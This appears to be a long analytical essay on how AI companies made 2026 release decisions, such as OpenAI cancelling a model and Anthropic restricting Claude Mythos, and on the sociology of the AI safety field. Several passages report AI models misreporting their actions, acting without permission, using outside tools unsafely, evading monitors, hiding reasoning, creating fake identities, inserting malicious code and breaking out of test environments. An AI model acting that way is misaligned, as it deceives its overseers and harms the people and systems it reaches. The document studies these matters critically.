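Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, broke the news in the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model it had planned to launch within days or weeks. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

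This time the researchers' objections prevailed. The company's leadership makes the final decision, but its discussion is not public, and it is unclear whether anyone argued for launching.

Deception by the model helped to stop the launch, which fits a commitment OpenAI had made less than a year and a half earlier, after the GPT-4o rollback. Before the rollback, OpenAI had used tests for deception mainly to track progress. It then promised to treat deception and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.

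The decision can't be credited entirely to the new rule, because the products had also changed. An agent that misreports its actions while operating other people's software is more dangerous than a chatbot that praises too much, and everyone at OpenAI had just seen from the Hugging Face break-in what agents could do. The old rule might have led to the same decision in those circumstances.

It is also unclear what standard OpenAI applied. When the company released GPT-6 Astra, it warned that the model sometimes tried to evade human monitoring, according to FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026). Yet 25 days later OpenAI rejected the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it did worse than its predecessor.

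Comparing a model with its predecessor is practical when nobody knows how much deception is safe. This can stop standards from falling between releases, but it also makes the last model's faults the baseline, which can begin a normalization of deviance. The comparison works only if both models are tested the same way. OpenAI's change log for the GPT-6 Astra safety report shows that the company had updated some alignment evaluations by 22 September, so an outsider would want to know which versions it used for each model.

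How much OpenAI gave up is uncertain. Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had confirmed it would not release the model. Zeff wrote that OpenAI would work on the safety of later models instead, and expected those to be even more capable. The company lost its planned October launch, but it could keep selling the previous model, which was less than a month old.

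### Claude Mythos: access for approved organizations

Claude Mythos can find and exploit flaws in software. Defenders can use it to repair systems, but attackers could use it to break in. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026), Anthropic limited Mythos to selected companies, including Apple, for this reason.

By November 2026, the restriction applied to only one version of a model. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore has to judge whether Fable's safeguards will work and whether it can trust each applicant for Mythos.

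Vetting customers does little to stop a model from misbehaving on its own. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in cyber tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 accounted for most of the 19 actions. A well-intentioned bank or software company could still have trouble with such a model, so the case for selling it also depends on how customers monitor it.

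Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and governments can refuse to buy Mythos. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September. But a review of a risk report does not decide which companies get access, and Anthropic can still supply other customers when one bans the model. Less is publicly known about the argument inside Anthropic than about the GPT-4o decision.

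OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. It gave selected organizations access first and planned to extend it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the strongest cyber features for a small group of testers. Two rivals limited a similar ability in similar ways, so the ability itself probably explains much of the decision, although OpenAI may also have followed Anthropic's example.

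### Three explanations for the same decisions

Each release decision has at least three plausible explanations. One is organizational routine, where established procedures and habits determine which evidence counts, often without anyone intending to take a risk. Another is deliberate commercial choice, where leaders understand the danger and weigh it against revenue, competitors and the company's reputation. The technical limits of the tests may also be enough to explain a decision, if staff act sensibly on the results they have but cannot measure what matters.

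| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational routine | Decisions change when a company changes its rules or who has to prove their case | OpenAI overrode testers in 2025, promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and cancelled one in 2026 | The models and the public pressure changed in the same period |
| Deliberate commercial choice | A company holds a model back when releasing it would cost more than waiting | Users' approval settled the GPT-4o launch, and a restricted model can still earn money | OpenAI gave up a more capable model just before launch |
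| Limits of the tests | Mistakes happen where no good test exists, and better tests change decisions | No launch test covered sycophancy in 2025, while tests detected deception in 2026 | OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off in GPT-4o, and staff already knew about sycophancy |

The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o came from routine or commercial motives. A committee that habitually trusted numbers and an executive who wanted growth would both have cited the user trials, because popularity suggests both quality and future revenue. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or competitor, but a company explaining an embarrassing mistake would have little reason to mention either.

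The timing of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision could support a commercial explanation. Beaumont notes that the news came a day before a White House meeting with AI executives and OpenAI's conference for software developers. Announcing a cautious decision then might have improved the company's standing in Washington. But OpenAI confirmed the decision after the *Journal* had reported it, so the company may not have chosen the date, although Jain did give the *Journal* an interview. Even if the decision helped OpenAI's reputation, it could still have been right on safety grounds.

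Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos is also ambiguous. Large companies with software to defend are suitable recipients of a tool for finding flaws, but they are also good customers. Anthropic would probably have chosen many of the same companies whether it was selecting purely for safety or purely for revenue.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts problems by whether they arise because scientists have not reached a consensus, because new AI practices conflict with established risk management, or because companies fail to carry out what experts already agree on. This distinction is useful for choosing remedies. A better test might solve a problem of the first kind, but the third kind needs someone with the authority and time to apply existing knowledge. The GPT-4o launch probably involved both, since sycophancy was hard to measure and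 OpenAI had left its own relevant research out of the launch review.

Routine best explains why the GPT-4o testers lost the argument. It may have helped the GPT-6.1 Astra researchers win theirs, since a bad result on deception can stop a launch only if the company treats it as a reason to stop. Mythos's dangerous ability explains its restriction better than anything known about Anthropic's internal habits.

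These judgements come from three cases that attracted attention, which is a poor sample because most model updates pass without a rollback or a newspaper story. If routine causes trouble mainly by letting small doubts go unrecorded, its effects should be most common in launches that drew little notice, where the public evidence is weakest.

### The records that would separate them

A dated log of objections and replies, written before each release decision, would distinguish between the explanations better than any public document. For GPT-4o, it would show whether a tester asked for a delay and how managers responded. If managers answered that the launch process had no place for such a complaint, that would point to routine as the explanation. If they talked about growth or a competitor's product, that would suggest a commercial choice. If staff tried and failed to turn the testers' unease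 into a measurement, the limits of the tests would be the better explanation.

For GPT-6.1 Astra, a researcher would most need to know the pass mark for deception and when it was set. If OpenAI set it before seeing the results, the decision may have followed almost automatically. If staff set it afterwards, the researcher would also need to know who proposed it and whether anyone wanted a more lenient one. For Mythos, the applications that Anthropic rejected would be more informative than those it accepted, because turning away a rich customer with poor security would be evidence that the company put safety ahead of revenue.

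Minutes of the launch meetings would help, but people write minutes knowing that a lawyer or a journalist may read them. Minutes can also miss important conversations. For example, minutes taken at NASA's end of the Challenger teleconference would have missed Thiokol's private discussion. An observer in the room could notice who stopped objecting and what people said after the formal discussion ended.

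A researcher in the room can change how people decide, as happened with the university chatbot team, and executives might be even more guarded. The researcher also cannot observe motives directly, and someone worried about revenue can speak sincerely about user satisfaction. Watching a series of decisions would therefore be better than watching one, especially if the safety evidence conflicted with the company's financial interest in some of them.

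OpenAI has proposed keeping records that could be of some use here. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company hopes such documents will eventually become "safety cases", structured arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Since a safety case exists to justify going ahead, researchers could use one to answer the questions above only if it also recorded the arguments that were overruled.

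### Using a model internally is a separate decision

A company that decides not to release a model can still use it internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The story drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

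That last option would protect the public from misuse by customers but leave other dangers in place. According to Fortune, the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in included one that OpenAI had never released. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Staff who rely on such a model for research would still face this problem.

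Both companies responded to Mills. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company is responsible for how it trains and uses its models as well as for releasing them. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security work.

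OpenAI's procedures now distinguish these stages too. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, has separate sections on containing models during research, monitoring them in internal use and protecting against harm after release. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin using it. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

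These rules create a decision that may get less scrutiny than a launch. A flattering chatbot annoyed the public within days, but outsiders may never hear about a model that misleads the employees who use it. Commercial incentives also differ, and many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs to keep their strongest models for themselves.

The Axios report is evidence of disagreement, but it is not a survey. Its anonymous sources came from inside and outside the two companies, and people who talk to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which is a prediction. Still, if many employees have such fears, it matters whether any of them can stop a model from entering internal use.

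### The argument from competition and regulation

A sceptic might accept all this and still think that outside pressures largely determine which models are released. On this view, companies release models because their rivals do, and hold them back when governments threaten to intervene. Managers who ignored those pressures would lose their customers or their jobs. The details of a meeting affect how a company explains its decision but rarely change the decision, so researchers who want safer releases should work on regulation or agreements between companies instead of studying laboratories.

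OpenAI makes part of this argument. In late November 2026 its leaders proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the reasoning that a lab can lose ground if it holds back alone. OpenAI says that its own pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. The company benefits if its rivals have to slow down too, but that does not make the argument wrong.

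Events in August are harder to explain by competition alone. OpenAI paused some of its work on models days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were competing in the same market and preparing to go public. If competitive pressure determined their decisions, they should have behaved more alike.

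The comparison is suggestive, but other factors could explain the difference. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Anthropic had reported similar escapes from its test environments, though perhaps less serious ones. The companies may also have differed in how large a loss from waiting they could withstand. Attributing the difference to culture or leadership would require knowing how each company interpreted its own incidents.

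Competition also does not easily explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model that it had nearly finished. Another scandal might have hurt OpenAI more than a missed launch, but a theory that attributes both releasing and withholding models to competition explains little unless it also predicts which will happen. That prediction depends on how likely the company's leaders think a scandal is, which they judge from the company's own tests and staff.

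Regulation has a clearer effect on who may use a model than on how a company decides that the model is ready. The Pentagon's ban keeps Mythos from one very large customer, and Californian and European rules require developers to document how they manage risk. But Jain attributed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to the company's own safety standard, not to a regulator's order. Fear of future regulation may have influenced that standard, and researchers might also find evidence of this in a log of objections.

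The sceptic is probably right that outside pressure determines much of the pace. If every company has a few weeks between major releases, even a well-run review has limited effect. But outside pressure and internal routine can combine, as they did at NASA. Competition might explain why an AI company has ten days to test a model, but not why it uses them to collect user ratings and ignores its most experienced testers.

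Labs would still have to make this kind of judgement under common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would verify that a lab can spot risky behaviour while a system is running. Until an outside body can do that, the lab's own employees will decide whether an ambiguous result counts as a pass.

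## What studies of the AI safety field show about how it forms beliefs

Lab employees who judge ambiguous test results need a prior idea of what danger looks like, and many get it from the AI safety field. The way the field forms its beliefs can therefore affect catastrophic risk, even though the field releases no models.

These habits influence which dangers people test for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that researchers tend to define the field's goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, although a simpler definition would cover any research meant to reduce harm from AI. If researchers have misjudged which catastrophe is most likely, labs that borrow their tests will make the same mistake.

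They also influence whose warnings officials believe. An epistemic community is a network of recognized experts whose knowledge policymakers accept as relevant. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied this idea to AI researchers and noted their access to senior decision-makers in companies and politics. Bareis and colleagues give later examples from Europe. In 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for similar warnings, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

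Labs and governments hire from the field. The evaluator METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Few people have expertise in AI safety, so some overlap is unavoidable. But if people who move between these organizations share a mistaken belief, it could appear in a company's tests, an outside evaluation and a government's advice, and look as if three independent bodies had confirmed it.

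### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's epistemic culture

The best-known study of how the AI safety field forms beliefs is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published in *First Monday* in 2024. They examined how people build and maintain the community through social, intellectual and organizational practices.

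Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*) that the team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange's grant-making body, to see who did AI safety work. She told Hendrix that she had expected the money to strengthen a small, close-knit group. Some grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and those professors did not necessarily look into the donor's beliefs.

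Ahmed and colleagues examined four "sites" where the community produces and passes on its ideas:

- **Forums and career advice.** The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. Ahmed told Overthink that researchers post work there without peer review, and that others quickly build on it.
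- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster. Ahmed added on the podcast that the community has its own polling organizations, whose figures on public fear of AI reach journalists and policymakers.
- **Research papers.** These turn a broad worry into technical problems. Alignment research, for example, tries to find out what people value, build those values into an AI system and test whether they hold up in unfamiliar conditions.
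- **Prize competitions.** A sponsor chooses a question and pays for good answers, which can draw in people who have never visited the forums.

The main finding is that recruitment and research reinforce each other. The places where people are persuaded to enter the field are also where they learn which questions matter, and where their answers are later published and judged. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, with members in companies, universities and policy organizations.

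Two of Ahmed's remarks to Hendrix suggest how this might affect beliefs. People wearing effective altruist merchandise would tell her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Someone whose friends are all in the field has a social reason not to dispute its central claims, although people can evidently belong without agreeing with all its ideas. Ahmed had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. An official who reads two reports may therefore not realize that they come from the same circle.

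The 2024 paper is best treated as a study of what the community publishes and funds. It can show which ideas circulate, but not what made a particular researcher accept them. It does not appear to be an ethnography, since it is presented as an analysis of the four sites and neither its abstract nor its introduction mentions interviews or observation. Ahmed told Overthink about a study that asked people what working on alignment means, but this sounds like a separate project. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the team worked, announced a talk by her on two separate collaborations, one on the field's epistemic culture and the other on the working practices of alignment researchers. A conference listing on Luma, *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, describes her fieldwork on American AI engineers as new.

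Starting with the FTX fund's grants creates another problem, because the fund gave money to people its staff knew or agreed with. Such a study will tend to find a connected community with ties to effective altruism, and can more easily miss safety researchers who never needed the money. Forums, reading lists and friendships probably shape beliefs in most young fields, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the AI ethics field in depth, so they cannot show that safety researchers are unusually insular.

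The paper also doesn't test whether the beliefs are true. Someone can adopt a correct belief because their friends hold it. Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers who listen to warnings about speculative risks have less time for problems they could solve now. Readers who share that view may take the paper as evidence for it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and colleagues when it describes a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. Ahmed and colleagues' paper supports the claim that members hold influential positions, but proving that they drove a policy would require following that policy from proposal to adoption.

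### A community or a meeting place

The sociologists Anna Thieser, Jack LaViolette and Gil Eyal of Columbia University describe the same field quite differently in *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*. They call it a "space between fields" where universities, AI companies, nonprofits and governments work together without agreeing on what safety is. They also use the term "trading zone", taken from the history of physics, where theorists and engineers could cooperate on an instrument while understanding it in different ways.

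Their evidence comes from three linked studies. In one, they examine how technical experiments make speculative dangers tangible. In some experiments, researchers look for behavioural signatures, patterns in what a model does that might reveal a hidden aim. In others, they build a microcosm, a small version of a feared situation. An existence proof shows that a behaviour can occur at least once, and a stress test puts a model under unusual pressure.

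These experiments suit the study of rare disasters, since one real case refutes a claim that something cannot happen. But a collection of such cases doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs. If researchers earn more attention for a striking example than for a careful count, they could learn a great deal about what models can do wrong and much less about how models usually behave.

Another of the studies maps collaborations and finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial worlds. The last study covers job advertisements. In an earlier version, described in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), Thieser and Eyal analysed 168 postings from 80,000 Hours. Employers wanted candidates who combined academic rigour with industrial innovation, independent thought with teamwork, and technical skill with clear communication.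 Thieser and Eyal connect these demands to a tension in the work, because safety staff may help advance AI while trying to limit its dangers, sometimes with the same methods.

The advertisements are weak evidence on their own. Employers in many industries ask for independent thinkers who work well in a team, so Thieser and Eyal would need a comparison with ordinary software or university jobs to show that AI safety is unusual. They also took the postings from the organization whose career advice Ahmed and colleagues count as part of the field's culture, and whose staff choose which jobs to list.

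Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal argue that the field's ambiguities are productive, rather than signs of immaturity or deception, because they let people with different employers and training exchange ideas, money and prestige. This may explain how the field grew so fast, but a field can grow without having good judgement. A university researcher and a product manager can both support "safety" for years and discover that they disagree only when they have to say whether a model is safe enough to release.

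Some insiders also see the ambiguity as a defect. *What just happened?*, a post on a forum that alignment researchers use, argues that no widely used definition of "alignment research" now identifies work that is reliably good for the world. It calls for more defensible norms and ways of holding people to account.

If Ahmed and colleagues are right, staff who move from a nonprofit to a lab or a government will bring much the same assumptions wherever they go. If Thieser and her co-authors are right, these staff will bring different assumptions and use shared words to hide the differences. Both accounts could be partly true, since a field can have a core of like-minded people and others at its edges who agree much less. Researchers could check by asking people who entered the field through forums, universities and companies to judge the same test results.

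### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

The AI ethics field is the obvious group of outsiders who could correct the AI safety field's beliefs. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched for 216 keywords and had a language model remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

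Roytburg and Miller labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. This is a large separation, since random pairing between two groups of similar size would keep about half of collaborations within a group.

However, 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These figures can produce an overall 83.1% only if the calculation left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. The headline figure describes a divide between specialists and provides little information about the half of established authors whose work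 touches both subjects.

The paper's claim that the links are fragile needs a similar qualification. Roytburg and Miller found that 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore seems to come from how AI researchers collaborate in general. The evidence that the two groups are far apart is stronger, since only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

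The network also leaves out preprints, company reports, and the forums where Ahmed and colleagues found much of the safety community. It probably includes some specialists in security or robustness who have no interest in existential risk. And researchers can read and learn from people they never write with.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which people handle the tension between the two fields:

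| Approach | What people do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Newcomers meet hostility, and people with mixed views stay quiet |
| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement and concentrate on technical work | Caricatures of the other side survive |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share conferences but keep separate agendas | Problems that belong to both fields get lost, and each reinvents the other's ideas |
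| Critical bridging | State the disagreements and work together on shared problems | Some differences may be impossible to bridge |

They favour the last approach and searched the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers for problems shared by AI ethics and AI safety. The 1,770 ethics papers came from two conferences. AI safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so most of the 1,780 safety papers came from the websites of research organizations and individuals. Papers in both groups discussed transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers dealt more with risks that new capabilities might create.

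Shared words may exaggerate the overlap between AI ethics and AI safety research. An ethics researcher who asks for transparency may want a bank to explain why it refused a loan, while a safety researcher may want to inspect a model's internals for signs of deception. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose to connect the fields' problems and not their communities, because the latter would require anthropological or sociological research. They call that research extremely important but outside the scope of their paper.

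### The charge of insularity

Celia Ford's late 2025 article for Transformer, a publication about AI, explains how the field came to rely on its own institutions. Universities had long dismissed worries about existential risk, and academic publishing was slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Researchers therefore created their own training programmes, funders and places to publish.

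Many of the field's donors have ties to effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers, funders and lab employees live near one another, and some are friends or partners. Ford argues that this made the field fast but exposed it to groupthink. Ford's article in Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder, which suggests that taking its money doesn't rule out criticism.

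One of Ford's examples is the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, estimates that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This is a reason to doubt that grantmakers drove the enthusiasm. But companies can fund this research themselves, so Anthropic's influence remains a plausible explanation.

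Insularity could also make researchers worry too little. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff searched draft papers for unflattering implications, which discouraged some projects altogether. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its drawbacks. Donors who fear catastrophe may encourage alarming results while companies filter them out, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

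Some readers who replied to Transformer thought the criticism was a few years out of date. They pointed out that training programmes now recruit beyond effective altruism, that most MATS participants publish at mainstream conferences, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had more academic projects worth funding than its £15 million grant scheme could support. One doubted that academia would look better in a fair comparison. Another argued that the field needs to be insular to make fast progress. But a reader who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford that the field hurries to produce results within its existing approach and spends too little time checking its assumptions.

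These comments come from interested readers, but *A Genealogy of AI Safety* supports part of their case. It finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that safety startups have raised about $268 million in venture capital. A field with several kinds of funder is less likely to depend on one donor's opinions, though the change may matter less if governments hire people from the same circle to decide who gets the money.

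For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the familiar story in which a misaligned AI takes control, while two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, and four leaned towards something quite different.

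McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, which makes disagreement more likely, and did not ask everyone about every topic. But everyone in the sample took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential and pessimistic organization, was available. The interviews therefore show disagreement about how a catastrophe might happen, but can't show how the field treats someone who thinks one is very unlikely. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, common answers included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical arguments, so people in the field may recognize its faults even if it is closed.

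Alignment researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues think. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that they generally did not consider safety work incompatible with making AI more capable, but wrongly predicted that the community as a whole would. A junior researcher might therefore keep an opinion private in the mistaken belief that most colleagues disagree. The survey does not show that this happens, and it found that researchers' general picture of the field was accurate.

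### A proposed code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules for evidence that would apply whatever a researcher's friends or funders believe. Ordinary AI research tries to show that a system can do something, and a good average score is often enough. But safety research has to give reasons to think a system will not do something, even when an attacker or the system itself is trying to defeat the test. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable if the remaining cases include a catastrophe.

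The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and explicit accounting for uncertainty. Journals, funders and labs would score papers against it on three levels. A separate four-level disclosure scale would let researchers protect dangerous or commercially sensitive details. The code would make it easier to check the evidence behind a claim, but it would not certify that a model is safe.

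Navaie tried out five related measures on ten alignment papers. Nine of the papers substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk, which is some evidence against the view that the field is overconfident. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

That last result is less worrying than it sounds, because a paper that announces a new finding can rarely cite an independent replication. Nobody has had time to do one. It would be fairer to follow each paper for a few years and count later attempts to repeat the work. Navaie also coded the ten papers alone and had no comparison group from other areas of AI. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

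Even so, independent verification addresses a worry that Ahmed, Ford and McLean's interviewees share, because a skeptic can repeat an experiment without joining the community or accepting its view of the future. The code would do less to improve the choice of questions. Researchers could follow every rule and still test for the wrong danger, and two safety researchers who learned from the same forums might make the same mistake when they check each other's work.

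### Whether the culture has caused a mistake about risk

None of these studies identifies a specific error about catastrophic risk and shows that the field's culture caused it. Ahmed and colleagues describe how beliefs spread, Roytburg and Miller count collaborations, and McLean collects opinions. Each study's findings make it more plausible that people in the field share some error.

Ford describes a 2025 paper that compares research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when hopeful researchers read too much into the animals' signs. The paper notes that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the scheming papers and already expects very powerful AI soon. It argues that the methods should be more rigorous because the risk is serious. The comparison identifies a likely source of error, but it does not show how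 many results the group has misread.

Later events make the comparison less persuasive as a general criticism. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute has recorded other unauthorized actions. These incidents do not prove that the models had secret aims, but they make it harder to dismiss warnings about uncontrolled behaviour as a product of the field's culture.

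Research on the AI field as a whole provides a better template for the missing study. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews and computational analysis to explain why the field came to concentrate so heavily on large deep learning models. They trace this to a new idea of scientific progress, based on benchmarks, that took hold in the 1980s. They connect that idea to particular weaknesses, such as models that nobody can explain and high levels of environmental harm. A study of AI safety would likewise need to identify a habit of the field, a result, and evidence of how the habit led to the result.

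A study of how the field forms beliefs would also need predictions that people wrote down before they knew the answer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes one source, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 participants answered 59 questions about long-term risks. Half were experts on the subjects and half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term questions. They made their forecasts alone before joining a group of their own type, so a researcher could see whether discussion with like-minded people changed their forecasts. Researchers can already check many forecasts about what AI systems would do by a certain year, though they can't score forecasts of extinction in time to learn from them.

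Forum posts could help show where a mistaken forecast came from. *From Paperclips to Bombs* combines close reading with computer-assisted classification to track how people on LessWrong, a forum central to the field, have described AI risk over time. A similar method could follow one claim from its first appearance to its use in a lab's tests. Researchers would have to choose claims before checking whether they were right, and include critics' predictions. Otherwise they could easily pick a few embarrassing failures and blame the field's culture for them.

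Interviews would need particular care because they can change the beliefs they are meant to record. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about advanced AI and its risks. *Quantitative Analysis of Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* found that five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

An experiment could address the question more directly. Researchers could prepare transcripts from models they had trained to deceive and from models with harmless faults, remove the labels, and ask safety researchers, ethics researchers and other computer scientists to say which were which. If safety researchers mistook more of the harmless transcripts for deceptive ones, the culture of their field would be a plausible cause. If they also caught more of the real deception, a lab would have good reason to keep hiring them, but might want someone from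 another field to read the transcripts too.

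## Whether outside researchers can get access and remain independent

To find out how a lab reached a decision, or whether the safety field's habits distorted it, researchers need private company material, such as test transcripts and early drafts, and staff who are free to talk. Companies have several reasons to refuse this access, some better than others.

### What keeps researchers out

The most obvious obstacle is secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information behind the company's safety work could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both kinds can come up in the same meeting. A sociologist could often describe who objected to a launch without revealing the training method, but readers may need the sensitive details to check her account. Outsiders also can't easily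 tell whether a company is withholding information to protect the public or to protect its lead over competitors.

Field notes are a security risk too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Few university departments have similar rules, and a rival company or a foreign government would be interested in an anthropologist's notes from a series of launch meetings.

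A lab will normally ask visitors to sign a confidentiality agreement, and its employees have already signed one. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story appeared. A strict agreement can even stop a researcher from saying that she has left something out, so readers may assume she found nothing.

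Companies also want to review what outsiders write. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared findings might reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Checking a draft for errors is reasonable, but a veto can influence a study even if the company never uses it, because an author who expects a veto may soften a finding in advance.

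Anonymity, the usual protection for people who talk to social scientists, works badly in a small population. Field and colleagues replaced their participants' names, described employers only in general terms and let people review their quotations before publication. These steps probably hide participants from strangers, but close colleagues may recognize a favourite argument or turn of phrase. Disguising people more heavily can remove details that readers need as evidence, such as the fact that the person a team ignored was the only virologist in the room. Companies are just as hard to disguise, since people in the industry know which one cancelled a nearly finished model in September 2026.

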